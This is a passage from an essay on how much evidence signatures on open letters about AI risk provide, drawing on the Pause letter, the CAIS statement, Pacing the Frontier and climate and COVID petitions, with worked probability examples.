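The best-known signatories usually join before a statement is published. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* notes that Bloomberg had already reported that *Pacing the Frontier* was circulating. The Next Web also wrote that "the names are the story", so organisers have good reason to recruit well-known people first.

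Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the Pause letter, also personally approached top researchers and people in the industry, and had hundreds of their signatures weeks before publication. The paper describes these early signatories as "unconsulted", meaning that they could accept or reject the text but had no part in writing it.

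Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote the paper for a class while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it has not been peer reviewed. Commentators had focused on a few signatories, such as Elon Musk, and assumed that the rest agreed with the letter, so the students asked the signatories themselves. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke to 21 signatories. Those who had no time for a half-hour interview could fill in a form. Unlike a signature, the form recorded separately whether the respondent thought a moratorium on AI development was necessary, whether they thought it would happen, and whether the letter reflected their own thoughts.

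Almost none of the people they heard from had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Some still liked the idea. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to give everybody a chance to breathe. Others signed despite objecting to the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

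They signed mostly because of what the letter might do. Reiner thought it gave companies a justification for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators involved, and said they would make a difference but a thousand signatures wouldn't. The researcher Joe Kwon would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates thought the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories", so the names already on it helped persuade him to sign, and his signature was not fully independent evidence.

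The signatories' worries varied just as much. Most of those interviewed brought up job losses to some degree, and others talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few shared the letter's concern with human survival, including James Koppel, a software researcher who was extremely worried about it. But many, including Vardi, were more concerned with current problems. Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and wouldn't say whether it was coming. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His signature is therefore decent evidence that AI needs regulating, but little evidence that it might kill everyone.

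The finding that few signatories expected a pause is less damaging to the letter than it sounds, because people often ask for things they don't expect to get. A trade union that demands a 10% pay rise may sincerely want 10% and expect 4%. Baeza-Yates and Vardi are more serious cases, because they rejected much of what the letter asserted or requested. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, probably described the usual attitude when he said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

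Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They surveyed only signatories, so they heard nothing from experts who didn't sign because they rejected the letter's caution, or because they shared it but disliked the letter's solution or reasoning. Most of the signatories they emailed didn't contribute. If all of those people had agreed with every line and fully expected a pause, roughly three-quarters of the people emailed would have held the view that the paper found to be rare. People with reservations may also have been keener to explain themselves. The paper mostly reports "many", "several" or "few" signatories without giving numbers. It therefore proves that some experts sign letters they largely disagree with, but doesn't establish what share of signatories do so.

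The signatories seem to have shared the view that companies were developing AI too fast, since every one that Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought so. That is a much weaker claim than the letter's, and a reader would have been right to infer it from each of those signatures.

Organisers can also borrow the authority of people who haven't signed by citing their work. The Pause letter cited research on the dangers of AI, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four experts objected to how the letter had used their work.

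### What Bruce Schneier thought he had signed

People should be less likely to sign a one-sentence statement while disagreeing with most of it, but they can still read it in different ways. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the CAIS statement, and two days after its release he clarified his view in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023): "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

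Headlines saying that experts had warned of extinction surprised him. He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He signed thinking that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

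Schneier misread the sentence, but the mistake is understandable. The sentence asserts that reducing a risk should be a priority and presupposes that the risk exists, so a reader thinking about the priority can miss the assumption. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes it easier to miss, because most people worry about those for the enormous number of deaths they could cause, whether or not anyone survives.

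The organisers encouraged a stronger reading than the text requires. The Center for AI Safety headlined its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk. The statement itself compares only priorities, and a smaller risk can deserve the same priority as a larger one if hardly anybody is working on it.

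The sentence also gives no timeframe. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. Schneier quoted this and agreed. All four were guessing about the other signatories, but nothing in the statement could have proved them wrong.

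Nobody knows how many other signatories misread the sentence, because most have no public platform where they would have said so. Suppose that, in the invented example above, another 10% of experts would sign the milder sentence by mistake whether the danger was serious or slight. The ratio for a signature would fall from 1.4 to 1.33. The drop is small mainly because a signature was weak evidence to begin with.

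### Proving that a signatory exists

After launch, organisers usually let other people add their names through a form, which allows fake signatures. The Pause letter launched without a proper check on who was signing. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that the roughly 1,800 early signatures included some in the names of people who had never agreed to the letter, among them China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun. Most fake signatures have no value as evidence, but LeCun's was misleading because he publicly opposed the letter, so anyone who believed it would have counted his opinion on the wrong side.

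The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says it checks signatures on its open letters at two levels. Every published name must pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by its vetting team. FLI marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration by them. Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 signatures on the Pause letter within two months, while FLI's own page shows 31,810. FLI doesn't explain the difference, but its checks may have led it to remove or never publish the rest.

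CAIS checked signatories from the start. According to its press release, it verified them by email or personal contact. Someone helping CAIS wrote in an online discussion that signatories had to confirm from their work email addresses. Some people missed the confirmation message, so CAIS made it more noticeable. The team still had to investigate possible fake submissions.

Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to stay anonymous, and readers have to trust that those people exist and work where the list says they do. One OpenAI employee, well known online as Roon, appears under that name alone. Zvi quotes him saying that he signed with his real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

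These checks don't test whether a signatory understood the text. Schneier would have passed all of them, and so would the person who hadn't finished reading the Pause letter.

### The bar for publication, and the order of names

CAIS also left some genuine signatories off its published list. The same helper said that deciding who qualified for publication was one of the main causes of delay, because the organisers thought the statement would have "greater authority (and coordination value) if all names are above a certain bar". The helper didn't say where the bar was. Someone missing from the list may therefore have refused to sign, signed but fallen below the bar, or missed an email.

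The bar also made the list less useful for one of its stated purposes, letting worried experts know that others shared their concern. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that many academics would get more from learning who had signed at their own university than from seeing Hinton's name, since they were unlikely to work with him.

Readers rarely get far down a long list, so the order matters too. The Center for AI Safety puts Hinton first and Bengio second, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* opened with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon was hundreds of names down, with no job title, though his resignation from Anthropic two months later attracted more attention than most of the famous signatures. A journalist who reads only the top of such a list will learn who the most senior signatories are but get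 a poor idea of the typical one.

CAIS gives each signatory one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", which helpfully stops readers from assuming that everyone on the list builds AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award in 2007, are under "Other Notable Figures", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic is under "AI Scientists". The press release was less precise, because its headline was about top AI scientists but its text counted the cryptographer Martin Hellman among "three Turing Award winners" without mentioning his field.

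The labels sort signatories by their knowledge of AI, but forecasting extinction requires other knowledge too. "Other Notable Figures" includes Bill Gates and a US congressman, but also climate scientist Alan Robock, former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. Kane probably knows more than most AI researchers about whether governments would cooperate against a new danger. A reader who looked only at the "AI Scientists" category would miss the signatories best placed to judge that part of the claim.

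### What one signature shows

If a text allows several readings and a signatory hasn't added a comment, the safest inference is that the signatory accepts the weakest reasonable one. For the five statements, those readings are roughly as follows:

| Statement | Weakest reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| Pause letter | Companies were developing the most powerful AI too fast in early 2023 |
| CAIS sentence | AI might cause human extinction, and the chance is high enough to justify a serious effort to reduce it |
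| Superintelligence Statement | Nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Governments should help to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case the world needs them |
| October 2026 letter | Developers should contain models capable of cyberattacks much better than they do now |

Even the weakest reading of a statement can attribute to a signatory more than he believes. Schneier signed the CAIS statement but rejected the first half of that reading. Cases like his are probably uncommon, though, and a reader who allowed for every possible misunderstanding could infer nothing from any signature. Many signatories believe much more than the weakest reading, as Hinton certainly does, but readers know this about Hinton from his interviews rather than his signature.

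None of these readings includes a probability, and people can make a very strong demand without thinking the probability is high. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that people shouldn't build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Someone who accepts that argument could call for a permanent ban while being 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone.

Someone with an even lower estimate of the risk could sign the CAIS sentence. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Even a 0.38% chance of killing all eight billion or so people alive amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which many people would consider a global priority. Both forecasters could have signed the sentence sincerely, and a reader couldn't have told from their signatures which estimate each held.

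## What the number of signatures shows

To interpret the number of signatures, which headlines usually lead with, a reader needs some idea of the eligible pool (everyone who could have signed or was asked to) and of how independently the signatories formed their opinions. A thousand signatures could come from nearly everyone the organisers asked or from a tiny minority. And if a thousand people took their opinion from the same source, together they may know little more than one of them does.

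### The Oregon Petition and Project Steve

The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small nonprofit, launched a petition in 1998 urging the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The petition said there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions would cause catastrophic heating. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* reports that Arthur Robinson, who ran the institute, said at a press briefing that more than 30,000 scientists had signed.

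The institute also published the signatories' degrees. Its list of 31,072 people included 9,021 with doctorates, 6,961 with master's degrees and 2,240 with degrees in medicine or veterinary medicine, according to EBSCO's *Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine (OISM)*. The other 12,850, or about 41%, presumably had only a bachelor's degree. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* points out that an undergraduate degree in any science was enough to sign. Signatories also vouched for their own qualifications, according to Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt*.

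Many people meet such a low bar. Critics have used US education statistics to estimate that about 10.6 million people had earned a qualifying degree since 1970. The signatories were about 0.3% of that total, and Skeptical Science notes that only a few of the signatories were climatologists.

Most of the 99.7% who didn't sign the petition had probably never heard of it, so the 0.3% figure doesn't show that they rejected it. The number of people invited would be a better denominator. RealClimate's *Oregon Institute of Science and Malarkey* (2007) reported that engineers, biologists, computer scientists and geologists were receiving the institute's second round of packages that year. If the institute invited 60,000 people in all, the 31,072 signatures would mean that about half of them signed, but if it invited 3 million, only about 1% did.

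The packages also gave people a reason to sign that had little to do with the climate. The 1998 mailing included an article laid out like a paper in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and a covering letter from a former president of the academy. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. People who signed because they thought the academy backed the petition might have signed whatever the evidence on warming.

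Opponents of evolution have published lists of scientists who doubt it, too. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, a US nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, responded with a parody called Project Steve. Only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, may sign its statement supporting evolution. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each Steve stands for roughly a hundred scientists.

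More than 1,400 Steves have signed. The best-known list on the other side, from the Discovery Institute, had about 1,000 signatories by 2019, and one would expect about ten of them to be Steves. The comparison isn't exact, because the Center went looking for Steves and the Discovery Institute didn't. But even if a Steve who accepted evolution was ten times as likely to be invited to sign as a doubter of any name, the adjusted ratio would still be about 140 to 10. Counting only Steves shortens the list without favoring either side, because people's first names have nothing to do with their views on evolution. The comparison shows that 1,000 doubters can be a very small minority.

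### Four per cent of the staff

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, has a much smaller pool than either of those lists, and the AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to measure it. thezvi reproduces his figures from launch day:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
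| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | about 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed, so a reader who knows only that over a thousand employees did might wrongly picture a general revolt. Half of the signatures came from Anthropic, which employs about a fifth of the staff counted.

But a LinkedIn headcount is a poor estimate of the eligible pool. It includes recruiters, lawyers and sales staff, who may not have thought the letter was meant for them, and people who have left without updating their profiles. It also leaves out people who don't use LinkedIn. Trask labelled one row "Google / DeepMind", but its denominator of 10,219 is far too small for the whole of Google, so any signatory who works elsewhere in Google makes DeepMind's share look too high. He counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name,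 which could also pick up mentions in comments or former jobs.

These errors are probably modest compared with the uncertainty about who received an invitation. thezvi thinks the organisers focused on senior people, since far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. If the letter had reached only 1,000 people at Anthropic before launch, the 546 who signed would be a majority of them. If it had reached everyone there, nine in ten would have declined or not bothered to sign. Trask's 9.8% is correct as a share of LinkedIn profiles in either case.

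### If everyone had the chance to sign

Suppose instead that the eligible pool is known exactly. Organisers ask 100 experts to sign a warning, and all of them read the request. Each expert has a 6% chance of signing if the claim is true and a 3% chance if it is false, and they decide independently. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 6/3, or 2. A refusal has a ratio of 94/97, or about 0.97, so it is very weak evidence against the claim. For *k* signatures, the combined ratio is:

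2^*k* × (94/97)^(100 − *k*)

The table shows the results for a reader who started at 20%:

| Signatures out of 100 | Ratio from the signatures alone | Ratio including the refusals | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.78 | 16% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 6 | 64 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 61 | 94% |

Four signatures out of 100 make the claim less likely, even though each of the four supports it. A reader should expect about six signatures if the claim is true and three if it is false, and four is closer to three. Someone who counted only the signatures would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 20% to 80%. Each refusal barely changes the odds, but the 96 refusals together multiply them by about 0.05, so the full evidence lowers the probability from 20% to 16%.

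The example shows that a list can't be evaluated from its signatures alone, however impressive they are. Trask's 4% isn't evidence against the danger, because the 6% and 3% are invented. With 3% and 1% instead, the same four signatures would be strong evidence for the claim.

### Reasons for not signing

The example treats every missing name as a refusal, but in practice many people in the pool never get the chance to sign. If only 50 of the 100 experts had received the request, the absence of the other 50 names would not be evidence, and the ratio for the same four signatures would rise from 0.78 to about 3.8. The reader's final probability would then be 49% instead of 16%.

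Fear of an employer has a similar effect. Suppose all 100 received the request, but half of those who would otherwise have signed kept quiet to protect their jobs, whether or not the claim was true. The chance of signing falls to 3% if the claim is true and 1.5% if it is false. A signature still has a ratio of 2, but the ratio for a missing one is even closer to 1, and four signatures have a combined ratio of about 3.7. If instead a company put more pressure on its staff when there really was something to hide, the number of signatures could even fall as the danger grew.

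Dislike of the wording is harder to allow for because it can keep people at either extreme from signing. One employee may refuse to sign *Pacing the Frontier* because they think AI development should go faster, and another because they want an immediate slowdown and think the letter's proposals are too weak. The second employee is more worried than many signatories, but both are missing from the list.

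These explanations for silence don't apply equally at every company. thezvi reports that Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, that its chief executive signed it, and that employees could sign anonymously. Fear of management therefore probably explains little of the silence at Anthropic, and the 90% who didn't sign there are somewhat better evidence than non-signatories at a company that disapproved. But the chief executive's signature also gives employees a reason to sign that is unrelated to danger, and Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. Both may help explain why its staff signed at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, so the gap doesn't show that they had seen five times as much cause for alarm.

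### Votes, followers and gurus

If we apply the invented 6% and 3% to all 26,259 people in Trask's table, 1,095 signatures give a combined likelihood ratio of about 1 in 50 trillion, near-certain proof that the claim is false. Another 105 signatures would raise the ratio to about 20 billion billion, near-certain proof that the claim is true. Signatures from another 0.4% of the staff shouldn't change anyone's mind that much. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that, given whether the claim is true, all 26,259 people decided independently of each other.

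The same assumption is behind the best-known argument for trusting large numbers, the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter is more likely than not to be right and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

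A signatory list shows how many people support a statement but not how many reject it. Under Condorcet's assumptions, with voters who are right 60% of the time, each vote for a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, and each vote against cancels one vote for. Only the margin matters, so a result of 1,010 to 990 is as strong as 20 to nil. A reader who sees 1,010 names on a list doesn't know the margin, or even which side is ahead.

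The other difficulty is that people talk to each other. Goldman imagines a guru with slavish followers who believe whatever he believes. If the guru signs a statement, his followers will sign too, whether or not it is true. Once he has signed, each of their signatures therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even ten thousand of them would add no evidence. This holds even if the followers are sincere and clever, because the probabilities are conditional on what the guru thinks.

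The philosopher David Coady calls this the non-independence principle and rejects it in *When experts disagree* (2006). He agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad way to decide between them, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples aren't convincing. The guru story leaves out how the followers picked their guru. When people who are good at telling whom to trust choose somebody, their choice is evidence in his favor, even if they then repeat everything he says. If a hundred capable young researchers could have worked with anyone and chose to follow Hinton, that is a reason to think well of him, though it is better evidence about his work on neural networks than about his views on extinction.

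Jennifer Lackey argues against the same principle on different grounds in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She doubts that real experts ever merely reflect someone else's opinion. Experts who adopt a colleague's belief still watch for signs that the colleague is unreliable, notice conflicts with other things they know, and take responsibility for defending the belief when challenged. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, for instance, signed the Pause letter partly because of the names already on it, but he had read it critically enough to object to its reasoning.

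Lackey and Goldman disagree less than they appear to. If a follower has a 60% chance of signing after the guru does when the claim is true, and a 40% chance when it is false, the follower's signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the follower signs 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the signature adds no evidence. Goldman's argument is sound for the second follower, but Lackey is probably right that most experts resemble the first. Most dependent signatures therefore probably have some weight, though usually less than if the signatory had reached the view alone.

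Zach Barnett offers a more practical test, whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain beforehand that 20 people would agree with each other, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them. The less predictable the agreement, the more each extra person adds. A reader can often apply this test without knowing who influenced whom. No leader from Meta signed the CAIS statement when it came out in 2023, but Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. Few people would have predicted that, so his name probably adds more than that of another safety researcher at Anthropic.

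### A thousand estimates worth ten

Statistics offers a way to measure how much shared influence costs. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The average of all their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

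*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. A correlation of 0.1 is small enough that it would be hard to notice in any two experts, who would disagree about as often as strangers do. But when 1,000 experts pool their estimates, their individual errors largely cancel out and the shared error remains.

| Correlation between errors | 100 estimates are worth | 1,000 are worth | 10,000 are worth |
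|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In each of the last two rows, adding experts hardly reduces the error. If each estimate is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 1,000 independent estimates is typically wrong by about 0.6 points. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, that error is about 6.4 points, and even a million experts would only reduce it to 6.3. Ten signatories from ten unconnected research traditions could therefore provide as much evidence as a thousand whose estimates are correlated.

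A signature is cruder than an estimate, so the formula applies only loosely to lists of signatories. Nobody has measured the correlation between signatories' errors, which would require knowing the truth about many similar questions. The correlation also varies, because people in the same team influence each other more than people in different countries do. But AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often move between the same few companies, so a correlation of 0.1 seems, if anything, too low.

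### Newport's rationalists

Cal Newport argues that AI company leaders' fears about AI are very highly correlated. His September 2026 New York Times essay, translated in Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026), traces those fears to Yudkowsky's rationalist movement. The essay casts doubt on each founder's warning and also suggests that the warnings represent fewer independent opinions than they appear to.

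Newport's evidence is mostly personal connections. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, through Yudkowsky. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI neglected alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), an early rationalist preoccupation. Newport concedes that Dario Amodei and Altman probably wouldn't call themselves rationalists now. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* adds that Jacob Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London.

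If Newport is right, the heads of the three leading laboratories shouldn't count as three independent experts. Suppose each one's signature on the CAIS statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 by itself. Three independent signatures would multiply the odds by 27 and take a reader from 20% to 87%. If anyone who knew their backgrounds could have predicted that all three would agree, then by Barnett's test they count as one, and the reader ends at 43%, which is far below 87% but still above the original 20%.

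To get all the way back to 20%, Newport would have to show that Yudkowsky, the original source of the belief, was unresponsive to the facts. Yudkowsky's history makes this difficult. He started out thinking superintelligent AI would bring a golden age, and came to fear it after thinking about how hard it would be to control. He may well be mistaken, but he gave up a hope he had built his life around, so he evidently wasn't just repeating what his friends believed. The fact that many engineers found his argument persuasive is also some evidence that it isn't obviously bad. How strong that evidence is depends on another missing denominator, the number of capable people who read the same essays, weren't convinced and went off to do something else.

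Singal calls Newport's case the "Weirdo Argument" and says people shouldn't dismiss AI safety advocates' claims because the advocates are odd. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. Zappable, in *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, similarly objects that Newport implies readers can ignore the people giving the warnings because they are strange. The objection is fair, since Newport's essay mentions group houses, polyamory and psychedelics, none of which bears on whether AI is dangerous or whether two people reached a view independently. But a shared intellectual background does bear on independence, even if everyone who shares it is conventional. A thousand economists who all learned from the same textbook would have the same problem. Singal's reply therefore answers Newport's weaker point, about oddness, but not his stronger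 one, about shared background.

Newport also tries to show what people without this background think, citing Nvidia's Jensen Huang and China, where the government and companies treat AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell. This is the right kind of comparison, since calm among well-informed outsiders would suggest that the milieu was producing the fear. But Singal is baffled by the idea of deferring to the Chinese Communist Party on human extinction, and Huang, as noted earlier, has a commercial interest in calm. Chinese experts are not all calm, either. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the CAIS statement. Hinton and Bengio, who came to the subject from academic machine learning, signed it too. A reader who accepts everything Newport writes about the three companies should count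 the rationalists on a list as a handful of opinions at most and give more attention to the signatories who came from elsewhere.

In a follow-up essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes of superintelligent machines that "we have no idea how to create such machines", and he thinks that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, the warnings are wrong however independent the people giving them are. But this is a separate claim, about the technology, and the history of the rationalist movement is no evidence for it. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo separates the two questions better than most. He considers the popular versions of rationalism and its neighbouring movements absurd, and says the number of worried people who belong to them gives him "a lot of pause", but he doesn't think it follows that AI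 is fine.

### What a survey adds

A survey partly solves the denominator problem. Researchers define a population before they know anyone's opinion, ask everyone in it or a random sample the same questions, and record the noes along with the yeses.

In climate science, a survey gave a very different result from Robinson's petition. Around the time he was announcing his 30,000 signatures, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman emailed 10,257 Earth scientists, and they published the results in 2009. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82% said that human activity was a significant cause of changes in the world's average temperature. Among the climate specialists who were actively publishing on the subject, 75 out of 77 said so. The survey's question was milder than the petition's, since someone could accept a human influence without expecting a catastrophe. But someone who had seen only the petition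 would hardly have guessed that experts leaned so heavily the other way.

Surveys can also show changes in opinion. Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ* that she has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, so readers can compare answers across years. A signatory list can hardly shrink. *Pacing the Frontier* had gained over a hundred names by the time Information Age covered it, and it could have grown by that much even if most AI employees had become less worried.

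But many people don't answer surveys, and response rates to Grace's were low. If 15% of a population replies and half of those are worried, the worried share of the whole population could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, since almost all the non-respondents would have to hold the same view. A list of signatures is even less informative about that share, because it shows only that at least a certain number of people were willing to sign, and readers usually have to guess what share of the pool they represent.

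A survey of three thousand Earth scientists shows what share of them hold a view, which readers can't learn from the number of names on a petition. But the scientists have read much of the same literature, so their errors are correlated too, and the table of estimates applies to them as much as to signatories.

### Two lists about COVID-19

Two statements published in October 2020 gave opposite advice on the pandemic, and each gathered thousands of signatures from scientists and doctors. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, proposed protecting the vulnerable while everyone else went back to normal life and built up immunity through infection. The John Snow Memorandum, which appeared in *The Lancet* later that month, called this a dangerous fallacy and wanted governments to suppress the virus.

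News coverage mostly treated the Declaration as a fringe view. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, tested this in *BMJ Open* in 2022 by counting how many key signatories were top-cited, meaning roughly in the top 2% of their field by citations. He found that 21 of the Declaration's 47 key signatories (45%) were top-cited, compared with 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (44%). He also drew 30 scientists at random from each of the longer lists and found five top-cited people on the Declaration's and three on the Memorandum's, a difference that could easily be chance.

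Ioannidis then found that all 34 of the Memorandum's key signatories had personal Twitter accounts, compared with 19 of the Declaration's 47. Ten of the Memorandum's key signatories had over 50,000 followers, compared with three of the Declaration's. He suggested that this visibility may have made the Memorandum's view look dominant.

Critics, including the surgeon and blogger David Gorski, attacked the study for using the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with their citations. The biologist Neil Hall had proposed the index in 2014 as a joke. Ioannidis was also not neutral, because he had been sceptical of lockdowns and had written papers with Bhattacharya. These are reasons to check his counts, but they don't show that the counts are wrong.

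The larger problem is that comparing the key signatories' citations can't show whether the Declaration was a minority view among experts, which is what Ioannidis set out to test. The key signatories came from 30 different fields, so many of the top-cited ones had earned their citations for work that had little to do with controlling an epidemic. Both sets of organisers had also chosen whom to list as key signatories. If 90% of epidemiologists had opposed the Declaration, its organisers could still have found 47 distinguished people in the remaining 10% and in other fields.

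The study does show that there are enough eminent scientists for both sides of a dispute to fill a list. A reader who saw only one list, either the Declaration or the Memorandum, might have moved equally far towards its view. A reader who saw both would have learned very little from the names about who was right, because the two lists had almost identical shares of top-cited scientists.

AI has rival lists as well. In July 2023, seven weeks after the CAIS statement, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. It had more than 1,300 signatures, several times as many as the CAIS statement had on its first day. The CAIS statement had the more famous researchers, and the two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a technology can do a lot of good and still carry a risk worth reducing. But someone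 who judged the risk only by the length of the lists would have had to reverse their conclusion between May and July.

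## Whether weaker signatories weaken the evidence

Organisers who want a longer list usually have to accept people who know less about the subject. Fortune (2025) opened its report on the Superintelligence Statement with Prince Harry and Meghan before mentioning computer scientists, economists, artists, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. A reader who trusts Geoffrey Hinton on AI but doesn't trust Bannon at all has to decide whether Bannon's name makes the statement less credible.

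Some people think weaker names are harmless because a reader should judge a list by its best ones. Every well-known truth has supporters who couldn't defend it. If their agreement counted against it, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer would have become less credible as it spread. Hinton also endorsed a text, not the other signatories, and the thousands who signed later did so without asking him.

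The opposing view is that weaker signatories do weaken the evidence, because organisers choose which names to publish and so imply that each person's opinion matters. A reader may recognise only 20 of 700 names and must trust the organisers about the rest. If most of the 20 know little about AI, the other 680 may know no more. Weak signatories can also mean that stronger candidates said no.

### Chains and cables

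In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce criticised René Descartes for trying to rebuild philosophy as a single line of inference, like a mathematical proof. Peirce preferred the method of the successful sciences, which support a conclusion with many different arguments, none of which has to be conclusive. He compared Descartes' method to a chain, which is "no stronger than its weakest link", and the scientific method to a cable, which can hold even when every fibre is thin, as long as the fibres are numerous and "intimately connected". In *From the Chain to the Cable* (2020), the philosopher Susan Haack points out that Peirce followed his own advice, for instance by defending his theory of categories with arguments from logic, experience and metaphysics.

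An argument fails if any premise it needs is false. If it needs four premises, and each has a 90% chance of being true independently of the others, all four are true about 66% of the time. If one of them has only a 20% chance, the figure drops to about 15%, and making the other three certain would raise it only to 20%. The four-part forecast of extinction likewise needs every part to be true, so a critic who shows that one part is nearly impossible seriously weakens it.

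A weak signature doesn't weaken the others. Each one is evidence only if the person exists, understood the text, meant it and knows something relevant, but a signature that fails one of these tests leaves the rest as strong as before. If Prince Harry turned out never to have thought about superintelligence, Hinton's reasons for worrying about it would be just as good. Alexander relies on this when he answers the charge that AI safety is a corporate plot. A reader who dismisses every warning from a company executive still has the warnings from academics with no company ties.

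Peirce's demand for connected fibres was about arguments, so it needs some care when applied to people. Signatures have to support the same claim. Moshe Vardi signed the Pause letter because he wanted regulation, and James Koppel because he feared for human survival, so their signatures don't combine into strong support for either claim. But signatories who copied each other provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Peirce also wanted varied arguments, and a varied group of signatories is less likely to share the same mistakes.

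### Three experts and twenty celebrities

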